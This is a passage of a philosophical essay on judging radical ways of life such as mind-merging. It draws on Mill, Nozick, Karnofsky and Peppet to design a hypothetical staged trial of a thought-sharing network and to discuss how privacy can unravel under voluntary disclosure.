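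Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a society with the best future humanity could feasibly achieve, so a society could fall far short and still be wonderful to live in. They admit that their view has a consequence many people will find hard to accept. If common-sense utopia has less than half the value of a near-best future, a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the near-best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction would be better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Rejecting that gamble gives someone a reason to doubt that common-sense utopia falls so far short, but no reason to doubt that happy people can overlook a serious wrong.

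The possibility of hidden flaws also counts against staying as we are. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that more interconnected minds might have experiences far better than any we know. If so, a society that refused to let anyone merge might be making a grave mistake, and its members would be unlikely to notice because they would never have had those experiences.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that there is often no safe option that every reasonable moral view would approve of. One error they list is locking in values before anyone has thought hard about them. A permanent ban on merging minds could do that, and so could merging everyone on Earth. But a later generation can repeal a ban, while it may be impossible to separate people who have merged into one mind.

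## What kind of trial would make endorsement informative?

A society could let some people try merging while others carry on as before. It would then have both people who know what merging is like and unmerged people to compare them with, whereas banning merging or merging everyone would leave only one of these groups. In *On Liberty*, Mill called for "experiments of living" in which people would test the worth of different ways of life in practice, so long as they did not injure others.

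Mill thought that other people's experience gives us only presumptive evidence. Their experience may be too narrow, or they may have misinterpreted it. Even if they understood it correctly, what suited them may not suit us.

### Communities that people can leave

In *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick proposed a society made up of such experiments. He listed people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha and Frank Sinatra, and could not believe that one kind of society would be best for all of them. His utopia is therefore a framework for many utopias. Anyone may found a community and try to persuade others to join, but nobody may force them.

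Nozick contrasts a *design device*, in which people work out what the best society would be like and then build it, with a *filter device*, in which they start with many alternatives and eliminate the bad ones. In his framework, people filter communities by living in them and leaving or changing the ones they dislike. They don't need to know in advance what they are looking for, and they can retry a rejected idea if conditions change. Nozick thinks this would be the best way to find the ideal society even if there were only one. Karnofsky points out that the utopia that scored highest in his survey resembles Nozick's.

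This filter favours communities that keep their members, whatever the reason they stay. Suppose three communities start with 100 members each and nobody new joins. A good one loses 5 per cent of its members a year, because some people get restless. A bad one loses 20 per cent. A third gives everyone Parfit's drug and loses 1 per cent. After twenty years, the good community has about 36 members, the bad one has 1 and the drugged one has 82. The filter identifies the bad community but makes the drugged one look like the best.

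Nozick might not mind judging a community by whether people stay, since he says the ultimate purpose of designing utopias is to get communities that people will want to live in. But we can't use their staying to decide whether wanting to live somewhere shows that it is good for them.

### A door and a rule for reconsidering

Karnofsky imagines a version in which people also choose how they will reconsider. Every citizen starts in a waiting room with four doors. One leads to today's world with problems like hunger, disease and violence removed, and another to a life of constant pleasure. In the worlds behind the other two, people have everything they need and spend their time on art, games and science, but in one of them they are also much calmer. Anyone can design another world and add a door to it. People live long enough to spend two ordinary lifetimes behind each door.

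Before going through a door, each person chooses whether to remember that they can return to the waiting room at any time by silently reciting a passcode. If they choose to forget, they find themselves back in the room after ten years, free to resume the same life or pick another door.

People who remember the exit are better protected, because they can leave as soon as they are miserable, but their choices are harder to interpret. A woman may stay out of habit, or because life behind the door has removed her wish to leave, just as nobody taking Parfit's drug would want to recite the passcode and get out. She may also leave a life she would have been glad to stay in. If she has a 3 per cent chance each year of a week so bad that she would walk out, there is about a 26 per cent chance that she will leave within ten years.

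The ten-year rule makes everyone stop and compare, including contented people who would never have thought of leaving. But someone could be wretched for nine years without knowing she could leave. Friends who remember the waiting room could not reliably convince her that it exists, because Karnofsky wants to protect people's choice to forget. She would also return with whatever values she had acquired behind the door, so she would not be judging by the values she had when she entered.

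An experiment could combine the advantages of both rules if everyone returned on a fixed date and knew they could leave sooner.

### A trial of a thought-sharing network

This trial is a thought experiment. It combines these writers' ideas with methods that medical researchers already use, but none of the writers proposes it, and the technology it requires does not exist.

Danaher and Petersen imagine a small implant that would let a woman silently tell her husband that she needs to get out of a party. Later versions might share sights, touch and emotions between people who consented. Suppose 400 volunteers sign up for such a network in 40 groups of ten friends or relatives. The members of a group will share many thoughts and feelings for two years, though anyone may disconnect early. The trial has six steps:

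1. **Record everyone's standards beforehand.** Each volunteer writes down what they hope for, what they fear, and which changes in themselves they would welcome or regard as damage. Otherwise, people might unknowingly revise their standards to fit how they turned out. A man who joined to finish his novel might later say he had really wanted company.
2. **Admit the groups in random order.** A lottery picks 20 groups to start now, and the other 20 wait three years. This guards against crediting the network with changes that would have happened anyway. If loneliness falls from 6 to 3 on a ten-point scale among members, and from 6 to 5 among those waiting, the network probably accounts for two points of the fall and not three. Comparing members with people who had refused to join would be misleading, because the volunteers may have been lonelier from the start.
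3. **Return everyone to separate life for a year.** Members who have been connected for two years may have forgotten what they used to like about being alone. The year apart lets them compare the two lives with recent experience of both, as Mill wanted his competent judges to do.
4. **Ask again, privately.** People may praise the network to avoid hurting their friends. A member can't give a private interview while nine others can hear her thoughts, so this step has to take place during the year apart. Interviewers see each person alone and do not tell the rest of the group what anyone has said.
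5. **Compare reasons as well as ratings.** Two people may both rate the network at 9, one because she sleeps better and the other because he can't bear to disappoint the group. If researchers looked only at ratings, they would mistake his attachment for evidence that the network is good.
6. **Follow those who refuse and those who leave.** If researchers interviewed only people who completed the two years, they would miss those whom the network suited least. They should also find out whether refusers lost friends to the network, since its members might never notice that harm.

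The researchers should also record how often members block a thought or disconnect for an hour. In the Finnish home-monitoring study, people partly got used to the cameras by finding places to hide from them.

The lottery has to assign whole groups, because a person can't share thoughts alone. This makes the trial less informative than its size suggests. Statisticians estimate how many independent people a sample is equivalent to by dividing the number of people by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how similar answers are within a group, from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (identical answers). If ρ is 0.1, as it might be among friends, the 200 people in the first 20 groups are equivalent to about 105 independent people. If sharing thoughts raises ρ to 0.8, they are equivalent to only about 24, so researchers need more groups if the network unites people more closely.

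Waiting may also affect the volunteers who lose the lottery. They may be disappointed, or may put off making new friends because they expect to join soon. Either effect would make the network look better than it is. The refusers can provide a rough check, since they are not waiting for anything.

The year apart is the hardest part to interpret. During the first month, members might want to return to the network because it was good or because they are in withdrawal, so interviewers should ask at one, six and twelve months whether they want to return. If most of those who wanted to return at first no longer do after a year, dependence is a likely explanation for their early desire, though people also stop missing good things, such as a city they used to live in.

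Some members will object to the separation itself. They agreed to it before they joined, but they may now think that their earlier selves had no idea what they were agreeing to. Nozick opposed compulsory waiting periods for people who want to enter a community, but he allowed communities to set strict terms, and members might accept a compulsory year apart as one of them. If a member refused to disconnect, researchers should not force her, but they should record her judgement as untested.

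### Small steps

Two years of sharing thoughts would show little about a lifetime of deeper merging. Researchers could increase the sharing gradually, and Karnofsky thinks societies improve through gradual change. He says that someone from 300 years ago who had lived through every change since, one at a time, might feel fine about the modern world. Gradual change also lets people make different choices. In his example, many people become extremely calm, others decide that this is making life less interesting, and part of the world chooses not to follow. He also says that many people now treat sex about as casually as Huxley's characters do, while people who want monogamy usually face no pressure to change.

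Danaher and Petersen's gradual route to merging has the same weakness as Ines's fifty small steps. Someone may approve of a step only because the previous one changed her. Karnofsky's 300-year-old might feel fine about the modern world because she had seen what the changes achieved, or because each decade had made her easier to please.

Researchers could score how much a participant shares with others, from 0 for complete separateness to 100 for complete merging, and check each level against the standards she recorded at the start. Suppose she wrote that she wanted to be less lonely but still able to disagree with her sister. At level 40 she is less lonely, and the two of them still argue about money. At level 60 she hasn't disagreed with anyone for a year and says she doesn't miss it. She approves of each level while living at it, but only level 40 meets her original standards.

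A conflict with the original standards should delay the next step but not automatically rule it out, because people can start out prejudiced and nobody can list in advance everything they might discover. The woman would go back to a lower level for a while and try to explain what she had learned. Her earlier self might have been persuaded if she said that most of the arguments with her sister had been misunderstandings, but probably not if she said only that disagreement now seemed pointless.

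Researchers could also ask a randomly chosen group to stay at each level while the others went on. Suppose people at level 20 approve of life at 40, and people at 40 approve of life at 60, but people at 20 are appalled by life at 60. Then nobody near the starting point has approved of the whole change. If the people at 20 did approve of life at 60, it would be less likely that the steps had just shifted everyone's standards.

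### When refusing becomes costly

Karnofsky's example of monogamy works because people can decline a new way of life without losing much, but they may lose a lot by declining to give up privacy. *Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) uses a standard example from economics to show how free choices can leave people with no attractive way to keep a secret. A seller has a crate that holds up to 100 oranges, and the buyer can't open it before paying. The seller may keep quiet about how many oranges are inside but faces a stiff penalty for lying.

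- A seller with 100 oranges announces the number, because otherwise the buyer will assume there are fewer and pay less.
- Buyers now know that a silent seller has at most 99, so a seller with 99 gains by announcing that too.
- The same reasoning applies to a seller with 98, and so on down to the seller with a single orange.

Peppet calls this *unraveling*, and thinks it threatens privacy now that people can easily prove things about themselves. He describes a driver who let his insurer monitor him for a discount of up to 25 per cent. If enough careful drivers do this, insurers may assume that anyone without a monitor drives badly. A company installing iris scanners in the Mexican city of León expected everyone to join eventually, because opting out "puts more of a flag on you" than taking part.

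People can end up worse off this way even if every choice is voluntary. Suppose ten drivers cost an insurer $100, $200 and so on up to $1,000 a year. With no monitors, each pays the average, $550. The insurer then offers to charge monitored drivers what they actually cost. The $400 driver would save $150, but her privacy is worth $300 to her, so she refuses. The drivers who cost $100, $200, $300 and $500 don't mind being monitored, so they accept. The remaining six cost about $733 on average, and the insurer raises their price to match. The $400 driver would now save about $333 by accepting, so she does. She pays $400 and loses privacy worth $300 to her, which leaves her $150 worse off than when nobody was monitored.

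A thought-sharing network could spread in the same way. Job applicants can't now prove that they are honest, so employers learn little from an applicant who keeps her thoughts to herself. If applicants could open their minds to an interviewer, the honest ones would have a reason to do it, and anyone who refused would look as if they had something to hide. Peppet notes that unraveling may stop where disclosure is expensive, where nobody can verify it or where social norms discourage it. Technology that made thoughts cheap to share and easy to verify would weaken the first two limits.

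Better information about the terms would not prevent this, because even people who fully understand them may disclose to avoid suspicion. Peppet discusses rules against asking for information, disclosing it or using it. A similar law for the network might forbid employers to treat a refusal to share thoughts as evidence of anything. The pressure to disclose may be fair if secrecy lets dishonest applicants benefit from other people's honesty, but giving in to it still isn't the same as endorsing an open society.

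People may also join because their friends have joined. To measure such pressures, researchers could offer the network to a tenth of the adults in some towns and half in others, choosing the towns at random. If refusers had fewer friends or worse jobs in the towns with more members, some later recruits probably joined to avoid those losses. Researchers should also ask every member whether they would prefer a world in which nobody had the network. The $400 driver would keep her monitor if everyone else kept theirs, but would prefer a world without monitors.

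Nozick recognised that if nearly everyone chose the same kind of community, someone who disliked it might have to conform. He thought this would not violate the person's rights, because nobody has a right to other people's help in living differently. Even if he is correct about rights, researchers should not count that person's membership as approval.

### Can people come back?

Nozick also saw that "If you don't like it here, don't join" has more force than telling members to leave, because by then they have put down roots and made friends. He suggested that people who join a community could sign a contract entitling them to compensation, which they could use to move out, if it later changed in ways they had not agreed to. A member of the network might want a similar contract that would pay for surgery and somewhere to live.

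Some losses would remain after she left. Nine people would still remember her secrets, just as people who had read a transparent society's open records could still remember them after it restored privacy. She might also be slower to make decisions alone, or still want what the group had taught her to want. So before admitting anyone to the full network, researchers should test whether people can leave a weaker version and recover their former abilities.

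With complete merging, the trial fails at the third step. In Danaher and Petersen's narrow hivemind, nobody can recover the members as separate people, so there is no one to send home for a year. Engineers might record a woman's brain before the merger and later build a separate person from the recording, but that person would not remember the merger and could not say what it was like. If the engineers added the collective's memories, she could describe the merger, but she would no longer judge it as the woman they had recorded. The trial can therefore test only degrees of merging from which people can return.

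### How to read the results

Researchers should publish their rules for interpreting the results before the first group connects, so that they can't choose rules that favour the answer they want.

The results would count in favour of the network if members did better than the waiting groups by the standards they had recorded, and if most of them privately chose to reconnect after a year apart. Their reasons for reconnecting should mainly concern things they had learned rather than people they would miss. Those who left early should have been able to resume their lives, and those who refused to join should not have suffered for it. Such results would support offering that degree of sharing to similar people, but not making everyone join or increasing the degree of sharing.

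The results would count against the network if, by their own standards, members did worse than the waiting groups, even if 95 per cent of them were delighted while connected. They would also count against it if many people could not function normally after leaving, or if most members wished that nobody had it. If people who refused to join lost jobs and friends, the network would have harmed them, however good it was for its members.

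Some results would leave the question open. If all the members wanted to reconnect but the waiting groups, given a free choice, no longer wanted to join, each group might simply have become attached to the life it had. If nearly everyone refused the year apart, the researchers would know that the network is hard to leave but not whether it is good.

The hardest result to interpret would be a thoughtful change of values. Suppose a woman writes at the start of the trial that she never wants to need other people's thoughts to feel complete. After a year away from the network, she no longer craves it, but she still thinks a life without it is incomplete, and she can explain why in terms that people outside it understand. Researchers would know what she prefers and why, but they would still have to decide which of her two sets of values to judge the network by.
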